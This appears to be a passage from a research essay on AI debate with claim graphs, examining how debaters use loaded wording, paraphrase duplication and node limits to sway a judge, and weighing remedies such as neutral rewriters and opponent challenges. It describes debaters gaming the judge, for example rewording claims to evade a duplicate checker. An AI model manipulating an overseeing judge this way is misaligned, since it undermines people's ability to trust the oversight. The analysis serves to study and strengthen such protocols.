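The natural remedy for loaded wording is to have every node rewritten by a separate model or person who knows the evidence. The debater who wrote the node has no reason to make it less persuasive, and the opponent has an incentive to make it weaker than the evidence allows. A rewriter who sees only Bob's loaded node can delete "reliable" and "just", but can't restore the "usually" he left out or tell that 13.8 days is spurious.

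*SUCEA* (2025) addresses a similar problem with claims that people deliberately worded to fool fact-checking systems. In its example, critics faulted the novel *Sister Carrie* for never mentioning the name of God, according to the evidence, but a writer reworded this as taking the Lord's title in vain. A model has difficulty undoing such changes without some direction, so the method retrieves evidence first and uses it to guide the rewriting. In a debate about a hidden text, the rewriter would need access to the text, which the judge lacks, and would have to be trusted not to take sides.

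Rewriting can also change a claim's meaning. Four researchers checked 282 of Wu and colleagues' reworded claims and judged that about 18% were no longer consistent with the original, even though the rewriting model was told to preserve the meaning. The figure was 10% when the model had only inserted one decorative word. The researchers often disagreed about which claims had changed, which suggests that checking the rewrites by hand would be unreliable.

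If each node independently had a 10% chance of changing, a 20-node graph would remain unchanged only about 12% of the time. A model that removes style may do better than one that adds it, but these results don't show how much better.

Automatic checking helps only partly. De Lima and colleagues had a second model check whether restatements altered a claim, and it rejected about 8% of them. One sample restatement in their paper calls Texas the birthplace of Stevie Ray Vaughan. It leaves out Dallas, so it would still be true if he had been born in Houston.

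A cautious rule would let the rewriter delete praise and emphasis but not change anything about frequency, quantity or confidence. This would protect qualifiers such as "usually" and "about", but it would also protect an unjustified "certainly".

Another option is to use several versions of a claim instead of choosing a single neutral one. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) suggests generating paraphrases and using all of them to assess whether the claim is true. A preliminary test on short factual claims gave encouraging results with one small model. In a claim graph, using several paraphrases would dilute the effect of any particular phrase, but it would also multiply the work. If every paraphrase still called the passport service reliable, the presupposition would remain.

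### Merging duplicates and limiting nodes

Merging Alice's three paraphrases into one node would raise Bob's claim from 0.40 back to 0.67, but it is hard to decide what counts as a paraphrase. *SEVA* (2026) reports that a model trained to check claims against sources rejected "reduce emissions" as a restatement of "lowering greenhouse gas output", on the grounds that "emissions" is broader. The paper attributes this to a training scheme that rewarded naming a specific error more than approving a claim. A checker that literal would leave duplicates in the graph, and a debater in training could keep rewording a claim until the checker no longer recognized it as a duplicate.

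A checker that is too lenient causes the opposite problem. It might merge "The passport office says expedited service is suspended" with "Applicants say expedited service is suspended" and lose the independent confirmation. One compromise is to merge the claims but keep the sources attached, so the judge can at least see that there were two.

Changing the formula would avoid that decision. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes max-based scoring, which puts the quality of attackers ahead of their number. In its simplest form, only the strongest attack counts, so three paraphrases with weight 0.5 leave Bob's claim at 0.67, the same as one would. Three separate objections with that weight also leave it at 0.67, which is a serious drawback when a case depends on several moderate pieces of evidence. Loaded wording keeps its full effect, too, since a single attack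 with weight 0.7 still lowers the claim to 0.59.

A cap on the number of nodes is easier to enforce and makes both debaters pick their best points. The 2026 experiments with a restricted AI show that limiting output can reduce persuasion, although the limits were on words and speed rather than claims.

A cap on nodes mainly hurts whoever has to refute claims, because a false claim often takes less space than its refutation. Suppose each side gets six nodes, and Alice spends all of hers on false claims that each take two nodes to refute. Bob can answer only three of them, and then he has no nodes left for his own case. Exempting rebuttals from the cap would help him, but it would also give debaters a reason to pass off new points as rebuttals.

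### Letting the opponent contest the wording

In AI debate, each debater's opponent already has a motive to find loaded wording. Alice could object that Bob has no evidence for "reliable" and propose "Expedited service usually takes about two weeks" instead. Bob would then have to accept her version or defend his own. If Alice has seen the evidence, this should deal with false precision and missing qualifiers better than a neutral rewriter can, because she benefits from finding whatever Bob exaggerated or left out.

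The debate could turn into an argument about adjectives. Alice could contest harmless words to use up Bob's turns, or insist on a weaker claim than his evidence supports. Penalizing her for objections the judge rejects would discourage this, but it would also make her reluctant to raise good objections that a weak judge might not understand.

Supporters of claim graphs can reply that short claims make loaded wording easier to spot. "Reliable" is one word in ten in Bob's node and would be much less conspicuous in a 120-word speech. That seems plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. De Lima and colleagues' participants read single sentences, and their judgments of false claims still varied with the framing. The experiment didn't include the same framing in longer passages, so it can't show whether brevity helped.

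In a simple test, researchers could show some readers a loaded phrase in a paragraph and others the same phrase in a node, ask them to mark any wording that the evidence doesn't support, and then ask how convincing they found the claim. The last question matters because a reader can notice a loaded word and still be swayed by it.
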